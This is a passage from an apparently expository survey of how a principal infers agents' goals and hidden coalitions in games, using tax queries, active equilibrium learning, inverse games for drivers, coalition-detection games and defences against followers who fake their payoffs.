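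If the principal sees only the followers' actions, its losses can grow exponentially with the number of bits per payoff, even with few actions and few types. With 32-bit payoffs, the lower bound on worst-case losses is on the order of 2⁶⁴. The proof uses games in which the principal earns something only in a tiny region of its possible commitments, where every type gives the one useful reply. Outside that region, the followers' actions don't reveal where it is, so the principal can only try one commitment after another.

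If all followers had the same type, the principal could find such a region quickly by using halving to follow its borders. But with a mixture of types, the principal may be unable to detect the borders. If half the followers switch from one action to another at a certain commitment and the other half switch the opposite way, the principal sees the same action frequencies on both sides of the border.

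The problem becomes manageable if the principal learns each follower's type after the round. Bollini and colleagues' method estimates how common the types are, finds the reply regions of the common ones and discards clearly inadequate commitments. It then halves the permitted error and repeats the process with the remaining commitments, so it never uses poor ones for long. The principal's total loss over T rounds grows only at a rate of about √T and, for a fixed number of the principal's actions, is polynomial in the size of the game. The principal doesn't need to know in advance what any type wants, but it does need a label identifying which replies came from the same type.

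## Inferring costs when decisions are continuous

The manager in the audit example changes its behaviour only when the audit rate crosses a threshold, so the principal has to search for that threshold. A firm that decides how much to sell can adjust its output slightly whenever conditions change. If the firms settle into a new equilibrium after each change, each response gives the principal information about their costs, and a few queries can replace a long search.

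Most work on continuous decisions writes goals as costs to be minimised. A cost is simply a utility with its sign reversed.

### What small taxes reveal about two firms

Suppose firm 1 sells x₁ units and firm 2 sells x₂. A firm's marginal profit is what it gains by selling slightly more, per extra unit:

- firm 1: 10 − 2x₁ − x₂
- firm 2: 10 − x₁ − 3x₂

The principal knows that both formulas are linear, but not the six numbers in them. Each firm increases its sales until its marginal profit falls to zero. If the principal charges firm 1 a tax of 1 per unit, firm 1 stops where its marginal profit before tax is 1. The tax therefore equals the firm's marginal profit before tax at the outputs the principal observes.

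| Tax on firm 1 | Tax on firm 2 | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

Write firm 1's marginal profit as c − ax₁ − bx₂. The three rows give

c − 4a − 2b = 0,
c − 3.4a − 2.2b = 1,
c − 4.2a − 1.6b = 0,

and the only solution is a = 2, b = 1 and c = 10. The same rows also give firm 2's three numbers, so one observation and two queries are enough for both firms.

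The principal has to observe both firms even if it cares about only one. Firm 1's output falls by 0.6 when its tax rises by 1, so the principal would infer a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, from firm 1's output alone, instead of the true 2. This estimate is too low because firm 2 sells more when firm 1 cuts back, which leads firm 1 to cut back further. With many agents, the principal records how every output responds to every tax and inverts the resulting matrix.

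A tax on firm 1 changes firm 1's own output, whereas in the audit example a payment to the manager changed only the auditor's behaviour. As before, the principal recovers the goals up to strategic equivalence, and because the taxes are in money, it also learns the scale.

As with the payment in the audit example, a tax that is too large reveals much less. If the principal taxes firm 1 by 8 per unit, firm 1 sells nothing, and the principal learns only that the firm's marginal profit at zero sales is at most 8. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls an incentive informative if every agent's response lies strictly inside the range of its possible choices. Whether an incentive is informative depends on the unknown costs, so the principal can tell only after seeing the responses.

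### Predicting the outcome from reactions alone

A principal that only wants to know where the agents will settle does not need their costs. Fabiani and Bemporad (2022), in *An active learning method for solving competitive multi-agent decision-making and control problems*, have the principal, which they call an external observer, learn how each agent reacts to the others. In each query, the principal proposes an action for everyone, and each agent answers with what it would do if the others acted as proposed. The method starts with some random queries and then repeats three steps:

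1. For each agent, the principal fits a linear function f̂ᵢ, with a constant term, to all the agent's answers so far.
2. It finds the profile y that comes closest to being an equilibrium of the fitted functions, by minimising Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − f̂ᵢ(y₋ᵢ)‖² over the profiles that meet the agents' shared constraints.
3. It proposes y to the agents and adds their answers to the data.

In the example, firm 1 reacts to its rival by producing x₁ = 5 − 0.5x₂, and firm 2 by producing x₂ = (10 − x₁)/3. Two different queries determine both lines, which cross at outputs of 4 and 2. If the principal proposes those outputs next, each firm answers with the amount proposed for it, which confirms that this is an equilibrium. When the true reactions are curved, a straight line cannot fit them everywhere, but it only has to be right at the equilibrium, where the later queries concentrate.

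Reactions contain less information than costs. If all of firm 1's profits doubled, it would react to firm 2 exactly as before, and the principal would still correctly predict outputs of 4 and 2. But with a tax of 1 per unit, firm 1 would sell 3.7 units if its profits were doubled and 3.4 if they were not. A prediction from reactions therefore holds only under the rules in force when the principal asked its questions. In their main application, Fabiani and Bemporad consider a grid operator that wants to know how electricity prices affect the charging of ten electric cars. They ran the procedure separately for each of 25 price settings.

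In their main theorem, Fabiani and Bemporad prove that if the fitted functions converge, and the limiting functions have only one profile that comes closest to equilibrium, then the queries and the answers both converge to a true equilibrium. Convergence therefore also proves that an equilibrium exists, which the method does not assume. The method assumes that each agent has a single reaction to any given situation and that this reaction changes continuously. Fabiani and Bemporad know of no way to guarantee convergence in advance, so the principal has to run the method to find out whether it converges.

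In a game with ten agents, the method reached the equilibrium in fewer than 20 rounds of queries. This test was easy because the agents' costs were quadratic, so their reactions were linear except where limits on their choices applied. Ten suitable queries would determine the ten unknown coefficients in each reaction. In a game with infinitely many equilibria, the method found the same one every time it converged. In a game with no equilibrium, the fitted functions were still changing after 1,000 rounds.

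The hardest tests involved three agents who each designed a controller for part of a shared physical system. On ten such problems, between 49.3% and 98.6% of runs converged, depending on the problem, and all the converged runs on a problem agreed. Fabiani and Bemporad had chosen problems on which the method had already succeeded once, so the rates on arbitrary problems may be lower. All ten problems had an equilibrium, so a failed run is poor evidence that none exists, and the principal should start again with different random queries.

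The method requires agents to answer hypothetical questions truthfully. The software in a car charger can compute its response to a schedule that the other cars have not adopted, but a firm may not know how it would respond to outputs it has never seen, or may not want to say.

### Steering and learning at the same time

Suppose the principal wants the two firms to sell 3 and 2 units. At those outputs their marginal profits are 2 and 1, so taxes of 2 and 1 per unit will keep them there. A principal that does not know the marginal profits has to learn them through experiments, which keep the firms away from the target. Vasileiou and colleagues study how to divide the rounds between experimenting and keeping the firms at the target. The "no-regret" in their title refers to the principal's performance, since their agents play the equilibrium in every round.

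They model each agent's marginal cost as a polynomial in everyone's actions, with unknown coefficients. For n agents and a polynomial of degree d, each agent has C(n + d, d) coefficients. That gives three for each firm in the example, ten for each of three agents with quadratic marginal costs, and 286 for each of ten agents with cubic ones. The principal charges each agent a constant rate per unit of its action plus a fixed amount. Among charges that depend only on the agent's own action and never flatten as that action grows, this kind achieves the target with the lowest charge at every action.

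The principal estimates the coefficients by least squares, using only the informative responses. If it then set the taxes based on its estimates and never changed them, it would stop learning. Once the firms sell 3 and 2 units in every round, each observation gives the same equation, c − 3a − 2b = 2. The true values a = 2, b = 1 and c = 10 satisfy it, but so do the false values a = 1, b = 1 and c = 7. If the principal later wants the firms to sell 4 and 1 units, the correct tax on firm 1 is 1, but the principal would set it at 2 if it used the false values.

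Vasileiou and colleagues express the problem as a bound. After t rounds, the squared error of the estimates is at most on the order of

log t / λ(t),

where λ(t) measures how much information the principal has about the combination of coefficients it knows least about. Random taxes make λ(t) grow in proportion to the number of rounds in which the principal uses them. Constant taxes add information about one combination only, so λ(t) stops growing and the bound stops shrinking.

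In Vasileiou and colleagues' method, the principal experiments by setting random taxes whenever its information in round t falls below t^γ · log t, where γ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Otherwise, it uses the taxes that its estimates recommend. With γ = 1/2, and ignoring constant factors, it experiments in about 920 of the first 10,000 rounds (9%) but only about 13,800 of the first million (1.4%).

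With probability 1, the squared error of the estimates then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−γ), and the sum of the squared shortfalls from the target grows no faster than t^γ · log t. A larger γ gives better estimates but requires more experiments. Both bounds are on squares, and the guarantees for the unsquared quantities are weaker. With γ = 1/2, the error is only guaranteed to shrink like t^(−1/4), so halving it can take 16 times as many rounds, and the sum of the shortfalls can grow almost as fast as t^(3/4).

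These guarantees require each incentive to lead to exactly one equilibrium. This holds if, roughly, each agent's own action affects its marginal cost more than the others' actions do. The two firms meet this condition because the coefficients on their own outputs are 2 and 3, while the coefficient on the rival's output is 1 for both.

Noise matters most when it affects the agents themselves. If the principal's records of the taxes contain random errors, the errors average out. But if demand for firm 1's product varies from day to day, the firm's output depends on that day's demand as well as the tax. Least squares then attributes part of the variation in output to the wrong cause, and more data do not remove the bias.

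The principal can make the errors from fluctuating outputs cancel on average by setting the same random tax three times. It takes the equation for marginal cost from the first trial and weights it by the outputs in the second, whose fluctuations are independent of those in the first. It uses the third trial to check that the outputs are safely inside their range. The guaranteed rates stay the same, provided the range is large compared with the fluctuations.

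In simulations with three agents, the errors fell at the predicted rates with both kinds of noise. Vasileiou and colleagues also simulated two agents whose costs contained cosines, while the principal fitted cubic polynomials to their marginal costs. The error in the principal's incentives fell at first, then levelled off above zero. Such experiments can make up for missing information about the coefficients, but not for a model that cannot represent the agents' costs.

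### Fitting the whole game before intervening

The principal can also run all its experiments first, fit a model of the game, and use the model to plan. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) apply this to a team whose members pursue their own interests. The principal is a mediator that knows the best outcome for the team and wants to move the members' equilibrium there.

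Sometimes the mediator does not need to intervene. When each member chooses a single number, Xu and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is best for the team exactly when each member's choice meets one of two conditions. Either a small change in it would not affect the team's cost to first order, or the member has reached a limit of its range and both its own cost and the team's would fall if it could go further. Otherwise, the mediator can adjust the members' incentives, for example by changing what each pays to use a road.

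To plan the adjustment, the mediator needs to know how the members would respond. In this model, a member's cost depends on its own action and on a weighted total of everyone's actions, such as the load on each road. The mediator knows everything except the weights, which measure how much each member adds to the total. It makes several random adjustments, records the equilibrium after each, and looks for the weights under which all the recorded profiles come closest to being equilibria. This is a convex problem, so an ordinary solver can find them.

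In the test, four vehicles belonging to one carrier divided their traffic among 31 road segments. Six equilibria were enough to recover the four weights with a total error of 0.0005. The mediator then tested hundreds of adjustments on the fitted model without involving the vehicles again. The best adjustment produced an equilibrium whose traffic pattern was a distance of 0.0046 from the team's best outcome. When the mediator skipped learning and assumed equal weights, the distance was 0.824.

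The comparison shows that a wrong model can ruin an intervention, but the learning problem was easy, because each equilibrium contained 124 traffic flows and only four numbers were unknown. The data also came from exact equilibria, so the comparison did not test how the fitting method handles noise. The method may be sensitive to noise, because it relies on the slopes of the agents' costs, much like the method that Feik and colleagues found to be fragile. Xu and colleagues' mediator starts with almost complete knowledge of the members' goals, whereas Vasileiou and colleagues' principal knows only the general form of the costs and has to estimate 30 coefficients for three agents.

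### Drivers' goals from noisy trajectories

A driver's decision is a whole trajectory, made up of steering and acceleration at every moment. In *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) infer drivers' goals by passive observation, from noisy and incomplete measurements. For example, a camera may record each car's position and heading but not its speed.

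In the model, a driver's cost is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of five terms that penalize missing the destination, coming close to other cars, high speed, sharp turns, and hard acceleration or braking. The drivers play a Nash equilibrium in which each commits to a full sequence of controls at the start. As in other passive methods, the principal has to set the scale of the weights itself.

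Earlier methods work in two stages. They first estimate the complete trajectories from the noisy measurements, and then look for weights that make those trajectories as close as possible to an equilibrium. The first stage ignores the fact that the drivers are responding to one another, and the second treats its errors as if they were deliberate choices. Peters and colleagues combine the stages into one problem:

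maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u, such that (x, u) is an equilibrium under the weights θ.

Here y stands for the measurements, x for the true positions, headings and speeds, u for the controls, and p for the probability of the measurements given the trajectories. The equilibrium condition helps determine what the principal did not observe. If only one speed would explain a driver's later swerve, the principal can infer that speed without measuring it.

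The combined problem is harder to solve because it isn't convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. To address this, Peters and colleagues start the solver from the trajectories that the two-stage method would use. They also replace the full equilibrium condition with one that requires only that no driver can do better by making a small change alone.

The researchers compared the two approaches on 880 simulated recordings of two cars avoiding a collision, at 22 levels of noise. Without noise, both recovered the weights. As the noise grew, the two-stage method got worse much faster than the combined method. In 104 cases, the researchers could not compute an equilibrium from the two-stage method's weights. This rose to 218 cases when the speeds were also hidden. The combined method had no such failures. It also did better in a simulated highway scene with five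 cars.

The difference was even larger when the principal had to predict the drivers' movements before the encounter was over. After five time steps, the combined method predicted the next ten more accurately than the two-stage method did after 15. In one case, a driver turned left early to avoid another car that they would meet later. The two-stage method treats the encounter as if it ended with the last measurement, when the cars were still far apart. It could explain the turn only by an extreme dislike of other cars, so it predicted that the two cars would rush away from each other. The combined method includes the steps still to come, so a modest dislike was enough to explain the turn.

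All the simulated drivers played the kind of equilibrium the method assumes and cared about exactly the five things in the model. The results therefore show that Peters and colleagues' method works well with poor measurements, but they don't show whether it works when drivers behave differently from the model.

### Choosing a motion that tells drivers apart

A principal that drives one of the cars can influence the other drivers as well as watch them, because they respond to its movements. It can act as the leader in a Stackelberg game and choose a motion that different kinds of drivers would respond to differently.

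Suppose a driver behind the principal would like to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed s of the car in front. She chooses the speed v that minimises

(v − 30)² + w(v − s)²,

which is v = (30 + ws)/(1 + w). The principal wants to know whether w is 1 or 3, in other words whether she cares as much about matching the car in front as about her own preferred speed, or three times as much. It considers both equally likely at first, and its measurements of her speed have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The last column shows roughly how many measurements it needs before the odds favour the right answer by 20 to 1.

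| Principal's speed | Her speed if w = 1 | Her speed if w = 3 | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | no number is enough |
| 28 | 29 | 28.5 | 24 |
| 22 | 26 | 24 | 2 |

Someone who only watched traffic moving at 30 could never tell which of the two predictions is right. The principal learns fastest at the speed where the predictions differ most relative to the noise, and a difference four times as large cuts the number of measurements needed by a factor of 16. Safety limits which speeds the principal can test, since braking to 22 on a fast road could cause the accident the other driver is trying to avoid.

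Repeating the most informative motion is risky if neither hypothesis is right. A driver with w = 1 and a preferred speed of 26 would choose 24 behind a car travelling at 22, as would a driver with w = 3 and a preferred speed of 30. The principal would soon be confident that the first driver's w is 3. If the car ahead then sped up to 28, the first driver would choose 27 and the second would choose 28.5.

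## Finding out which agents share a goal

A driver who slows down to let another car in may dislike being close to other cars, or she may be travelling with the people in it. Methods that assign every agent its own goal allow only the first explanation.

A coalition is a set of agents who choose their actions together to maximise the sum of their utilities. An agent who works alone forms a coalition of one. A coalition structure divides the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one.

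### How a hidden coalition distorts the inferred goals

If the two firms that always cut their prices secretly shared their profits, they would keep prices high instead, because that brings them 6 in total, compared with 5 if one cuts and 2 if both do. A principal who assumed that each firm kept its own profits would infer that neither could gain by cutting alone, when each could gain 2. The principal would then wrongly predict that prices would stay high if the firms stopped sharing.

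The same mistake distorts estimates of costs. Economists can seldom observe a firm's costs, so they subtract an estimated markup from its price. As Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Testing Firm Conduct*, the markup depends on how the firms are assumed to behave. Hong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct*, give a formula for a standard model of demand, called logit:

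markup = 1 / (α(1 − s)),

where α measures how strongly buyers react to price and s is the combined market share of all products priced together. Suppose two firms each have 30% of the market and charge 10, and α is 0.5. If they set prices separately, the markup is about 2.9 and the cost about 7.1. If they set prices together, both numbers are 5.

Taxes do not remove the ambiguity. Suppose again that the firms have marginal profits of 10 − 2x₁ − x₂ and 10 − x₁ − 3x₂, but now share profits. Each extra unit that firm 1 sells also lowers firm 2's profit by x₂, so firm 1 acts as if its marginal profit were 10 − 2x₁ − 2x₂. Under any taxes or subsidies, the firms respond exactly like separate firms that do each other twice as much harm. The principal therefore needs some knowledge of the payoffs to find out who works together.

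### Looking for coalitions by watching

Partners and competitors respond differently to some changes in a market. In the logit model, when one firm improves its product, a competitor lowers its price, but a partner that shares the first firm's profits raises its price, because some of the customers it loses will go to the first firm. Hong and colleagues' test predicts a firm's prices in two ways, once using the features of the firm's other products and once adding the features of its suspected partners' products. If the second prediction is more accurate, the firms are probably colluding.

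In South Korea, the test indicated that car brands with the same parent company set prices to maximise their joint profit. It found no collusion among makers of instant noodles in the 2010s, although the competition authority had long suspected them. The principal must name the suspects in advance, and the test fails if every firm sells only one product. Duarte and colleagues warn that tests of this kind can be inconclusive. In the yogurt market, they found that several commonly used sources of variation were too weak to distinguish the candidate models.

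If the principal knows the payoffs, it can work out which teams would make the observed actions most likely. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) did this for three simulated hunters, who could each catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other hunter to catch a stag and split 20 points. For each possible arrangement of teams, the program computes how the hunters would move if each team maximised its total reward, and updates the arrangement's probability after every move. After a few moves, the program's conclusions closely matched those of 37 people who watched the same nine scenes.

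Other methods look for signs of collusion without modelling the agents' plans. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's, and tests this on repeated rock paper scissors and on poker. But agents who aren't colluding also act alike when they react to the same news. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013) instead checks whether players benefit from each other's actions, whatever form their cooperation takes.

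### A game that tests one pair

A principal who designs the game sets the payoffs, so the coalition structure is the only unknown. Xu, Ling and Fang (2023) introduced this approach, which they call coalition structure learning, in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*. They were motivated partly by collusion on platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers reportedly logging off together to create a shortage and raise fares.

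The basic test has two agents play the price game above while every other agent has only one available action. The principal proposes that both cut their prices and checks whether this is an equilibrium when each coalition counts as a single player. It is an equilibrium unless the two agents belong to the same coalition, in which case they reject the proposal because they can raise their total from 2 to 6.

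*Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) uses a simpler game, the directed prisoner's dilemma. Only agent j has a choice. It can do nothing or give up 1 unit so that agent i gains 2.

| | j does nothing | j gives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent i's payoff | 0 | 2 |
| Agent j's payoff | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

The principal proposes that j do nothing. If j cares only about its own payoff, it agrees. If j shares rewards with i, it gives instead, because giving earns the pair 1 overall.

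Testing agents one pair at a time is slow, because 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (Black, Mazumdar and Saha, 2025) reviews how many tests it takes to find hidden groups this way. If the principal has to choose all the pairs in advance, it needs on the order of n² tests for n agents, even with only three groups. If it can use earlier answers to choose later pairs, it needs on the order of nk tests for k groups, or about 100,000 for 1,000 agents in 100 groups.

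### Combining the tests

The principal can put many tests into one game. Each agent makes a separate choice in every test that involves it, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those tests. Since a choice in one test does not affect the payoffs in another, a coalition does best by treating each test as if it were the only one.

Suppose the principal tests agent 5 against agents 1, 2 and 3. Agent 5 can make a gift to any of them, and the principal proposes that it make none. Agent 5 departs from the proposal if at least one of the three is its partner. The principal can thus learn from one game whether an agent has a partner in a set of agents, and can then find the partner by repeatedly halving the set.

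Xu, Ling and Fang's method, Iterative Grouping, does this for one agent at a time:

1. It tests the agent against everyone not yet known to be in its coalition.
2. If the proposal is an equilibrium, the coalition is complete, and the method moves on to the next agent.
3. Otherwise, it tests the agent against half of the others. If that proposal is an equilibrium, the partner is in the other half. It keeps halving until one partner is left.
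4. It merges the two agents' groups and returns to step 1.

Each search takes about log₂ n games and reduces the number of groups by one, so there are at most n − 1 searches. In total, the principal needs at most

n log₂ n + 3n

games, or about 13,000 for 1,000 agents. This is far fewer than 100,000, but testing pairs is about as good when there are only ten coalitions, since nk is then 10,000.

### Why fewer games cannot be enough

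The lower bound comes from counting the possible answers. Four agents can form 15 coalition structures: one with everyone together, four with three agents together and one alone, three with two pairs, six with one pair and two agents alone, and one with everyone alone. If the principal gets one yes-or-no answer per game, three games can produce only 2³ = 8 sequences of answers, so it needs at least four games to distinguish all 15 structures.

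For n agents, the number of possible structures is the Bell number Bₙ, so the principal needs at least log₂ Bₙ yes-or-no answers. This minimum grows like n log₂ n, so no method can do much better than Iterative Grouping when n is very large. For 1,000 agents, the minimum is still only about 6,400 games, roughly half of what Iterative Grouping may need.

A principal who sees which agents depart from the proposal gets n answers from each game instead of one. This divides the earlier minimum by n, leaving about log₂ n games, or at least seven for 1,000 agents. Xu, Feng and Fang argue that such observations are often realistic, since a ride-hailing platform can see which drivers log off under a given pricing scheme. But the counting argument does not prove that any method can achieve this minimum. Redundant answers add no information, so the principal must design each game to make different agents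 reveal different things.

### Searching for everyone's partner at once

Xu, Feng and Fang's method, simultaneous binary search, numbers the agents and looks for the lowest-numbered member of each agent's coalition. In the first game, it tests every agent against all lower-numbered agents. An agent that makes no gift has no lower-numbered partner, so it is the lowest-numbered member of its coalition. For every other agent, the method then tests the lower-numbered half of the remaining candidates. It keeps that half if the agent gives and the rest if it doesn't.

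All these searches can run in the same games because an agent's response depends only on the gifts it can make itself. Each search looks for the lowest-numbered partner so that all members of a coalition lead to the same agent.

Suppose there are four agents, with hidden coalitions {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Agent 1 has no agents below it, so it makes no choices.

| Game | Agent | Can give to | Response | Candidates left |
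|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | Does nothing | None |
| First | 3 | 1, 2 | Departs from proposal | 1, 2 |
| First | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Departs from proposal | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | Does nothing | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | Departs from proposal | 1 |

After the first game, the principal knows that agents 1 and 2 are in different coalitions and that agents 3 and 4 each have a lower-numbered partner. In the second game, it tests both of them against agent 1. A gift from agent 3 would cost its coalition 1 and benefit only a stranger, so agent 3 does nothing, and its partner must be agent 2. A gift from agent 4 raises its coalition's total by 1, so agent 4 gives. Two games have revealed the whole structure. (In the published paper, Xu, Feng and Fang's figure caption for this example reverses both results of the second game, which contradicts their own rule.)

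If agent 4 had not given to agent 1, the principal would have needed a third game to choose between agents 2 and 3. In general, the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 games. For 1,000 agents, that is at most 11 games, while the counting argument gives a minimum of seven.

These numbers depend on the principal seeing only whether each agent departs from the proposal. If it could also see who each agent gives to, the first game would be enough, because each agent's giving would reveal all its lower-numbered partners. A principal that runs the game itself can often record this, and should when it can.

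### Roads, networks and auctions

A principal may be limited to certain types of game, so Xu, Feng and Fang look for tests that work within three common types.

In a congestion game, suppose agent i must take a road whose delay equals the number of users, and agent j can either share it or take another road with a fixed delay of 2.5. If they share, each has a delay of 2. If j takes the other road, its own delay rises to 2.5 but i's falls to 1, so their total falls from 4 to 3.5. Agent j therefore takes the other road only if i is its partner. The principal can combine these tests by giving each pair its own roads, and again needs at most log₂ n + 2 games.

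In a graphical game where each agent has at most d neighbours, most pairs of agents cannot affect each other's payoffs, so their responses cannot show whether they share rewards. The principal must make every pair neighbours in at least one game, which takes at least (n − 1)/d games. Xu, Feng and Fang divide the agents into blocks of d/2. For each agent, they find the block containing the nearest lower-numbered agent that shares its rewards, then search within that block.

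Auctions are harder because each has only one winner. In the type that both papers study, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or a personal minimum price, whichever is higher. A coalition can pass the item to the member who values it most. To test agent i, the principal chooses an item worth 1 to i and nothing to anyone else, sets i's minimum price at 1 and everyone else's at 0, and proposes that everyone bid 0. Another agent has a reason to bid more only if it can pass the item to i. But each coalition needs only one member to bid, so the principal has to exclude that bidder and run the auction again to find the other members.

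The table gives the upper bounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition.

| Type of game | Games needed, at most | For 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any | log₂ n + 2 | 11 |
| Congestion | log₂ n + 2 | 11 |
| Graphical | 2n/d + 2 log₂ d + 1 | 109 if d is 20 |
| Auction | (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 | 66 if c is 5 |

If a coalition might have more than 90 of the 1,000 agents, the principal should use a simpler auction method from the same paper, which needs at most n − 1 auctions.

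### Auctions with values the principal cannot choose

A real auctioneer can't decide how much an item is worth to each bidder. Xu, Ling and Fang study an auctioneer who knows these values but can set only the minimum prices. The auctioneer learns only whether honest bidding is an equilibrium.

Suppose one bidder values an item at 100 and the next-highest value is 80. The auctioneer sets a minimum price of 80 for the bidders it wants to test and 100 for everyone else. The top bidder would have to pay 100, so it gains nothing by winning. If it has a partner in the tested set, the partner can win at 80 and pass the item to the top bidder. This earns the coalition 20, so honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium.

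The auctioneer can use each item to test only the bidder who values it most. It therefore runs a separate search for each bidder and advances the one for whichever bidder values the next item most. If every bidder is equally likely to have the highest value, the expected number of auctions for n bidders is at most about 4.16 n log₂ n, or 41,500 for 1,000 bidders.

In simulations with 1,000 bidders, the method did considerably better. In 99% of runs, it needed at most 11,482 auctions when all bidders were in one coalition, and at most 19,510 when the number of coalitions was random. The paper gives a figure of 7,915 when all bidders were separate, but this seems too low. Every bidder must have the highest value at least once before the method can finish. By the paper's theorem, that takes about 7,500 auctions on average, and a standard calculation gives roughly a 30% chance of needing more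 than 7,915.

These simulations measure how quickly the search finishes when all bidders behave exactly as the model assumes. *Deviate or Not* contains no experiments, so neither paper shows how the tests would work on real coalitions.

### Partial, overlapping and hidden coalitions

Both papers assume that partners share their rewards completely. Hong and colleagues allow for partial sharing, in which a firm values each unit of its partner's profit at φ units of its own, with φ between 0 and 1. In the directed prisoner's dilemma, such an agent gives only if 2φ is greater than 1, so partners who value each other's gains at 40% of their own would look like strangers. The principal can detect weaker ties by making gifts worth more to the recipient. If agent j can give up 1 so that i gains 10, j gives whenever φ is above 0.1. But an agent that places a small value on everyone's gains would then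 appear to be everyone's partner.

The test can also give agents a reason to cooperate even if they share no goal. Agent i gains 2 from a gift that costs j 1, so if the two can talk, both would profit from a deal in which i pays j 1.5 to make it. The principal has to prevent such deals, or at least run the games before the agents have time to arrange them.

A second assumption is that coalitions do not overlap. Suppose agent 2 works with agent 1 on some business and with agent 3 on other business, but agents 1 and 3 do not work together. If agent 2 gives to agent 1 and agent 3 gives to agent 2, simultaneous binary search puts all three in one coalition. Testing agent 3 against agent 1 shows that they are not partners, but the method uses that result only to conclude that agent 3's partner must be agent 2. A principal who suspects overlaps should test the remaining pairs separately. *Offline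 Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) allows overlaps, but it studies which coalitions would be stable, not how to uncover existing ones.

Mistakes can spread in a similar way. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of responding wrongly, about ten will do so in the first game alone, and one false link can merge two large coalitions. Repeating every game three times and taking each agent's majority response reduces the expected number of errors to about 0.3 per game, but requires 33 games instead of 11.

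The principal also has to pay for the gifts. Each gift adds 1 unit to the agents' total payoff, so if all 1,000 agents belonged to one coalition, the first game would cost 499,500 units. Smaller stakes would cost less, but the agents might then not bother to respond.

Finally, the agents must not try to hide their coalition, which they could do by turning down the gifts. Both papers leave this problem for future work. It matters because one proposed use is detecting collusion among automated traders, and colluders have good reason to hide that they are working together.

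## When agents mislead or the behaviour model is wrong

Every method so far relies on a model of how the agents behave. If the agents answer falsely, misjudge one another or choose less carefully than the model assumes, more data only makes the principal more confident in the wrong goals.

### Pretending to have other payoffs

An agent that knows the principal is studying it can respond as if it had different payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) works out how much the agent can gain by doing this. The principal is the leader and the agent is the follower. The principal learns the agent's payoffs from its responses, then commits to the strategy that would be best if those payoffs were real. The agent chooses a set of false payoffs and responds according to them throughout.

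One of their examples amounts to dividing a prize worth 1. The principal commits to keeping the prize with probability x and giving it to the follower otherwise. The follower can accept or walk away, and walking away leaves the principal with nothing. Suppose walking away is really worth 0.2 to the follower.

| Follower acts as if walking away were worth | Principal keeps the prize with probability | Principal's average payoff | Follower's true average payoff |
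|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the truth) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The amount the principal can guarantee itself, whatever the follower does, limits such gains. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about every combination of commitment and reply that gives the principal at least this amount, and no others. In the example, this amount is zero because the follower can always walk away, so the follower can take almost the whole prize.

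A follower that knows the principal's payoffs can find its best pretence in polynomial time. For each of its possible replies, it solves one linear program to find the commitment it most prefers among those that leave the principal the guaranteed amount. It then picks the best of these commitments and constructs false payoffs that lead the principal to choose it. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, the follower can make that commitment the principal's only best choice.

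Checking a follower's answers for consistency catches only careless deception. If a follower refused half of the prize but accepted a smaller share, the check would expose it, because no fixed payoffs produce both answers. But a follower deceives best by answering every query as if it had payoffs that another follower could really have, and those answers are consistent.

The follower loses some reward by pretending during the tests. If walking away is worth 0.2, it loses 0.3 each time it refuses a half share. After a hundred refusals it has lost 30 units, which it recovers in 43 rounds if the principal then gives it 0.9 per round instead of 0.2. Long tests therefore deter pretence only if the principal will deal with the follower briefly afterwards. The principal can also observe how the follower treats people who are not trying to learn from it, since it has less reason to pretend with them.

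### Making honesty pay

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defence for a principal that knows which types of follower are possible and how common each is. Before it starts learning, the principal publishes a menu stating how it will treat each type. It designs the menu so that a follower gains nothing by imitating another type, or at least harms the principal less by doing so.

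In the paper's example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher raids one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. If the raided area is unguarded, type A gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while type B gains 1 in either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The rangers gain 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and lose 1 if they patrol the wrong area.

If the rangers know the poacher is type A, they should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which earns them 0.5. If they know the poacher is type B, they should patrol each area half the time, which earns them 0. But if they have to learn the poacher's type before responding to it, type A behaves like type B, raids area 1 under the weaker patrol and gains 1 on average. The rangers then earn 0 against both types.

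The solution is for the rangers to patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time against an apparent type B. A real type B then raids area 2. To keep up the imitation, a type A must also raid area 2, where it loses 1/3 on average, so it does better to behave honestly. The rangers lose only 0.005 against type B, and their overall average is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if the poachers could not deceive them.

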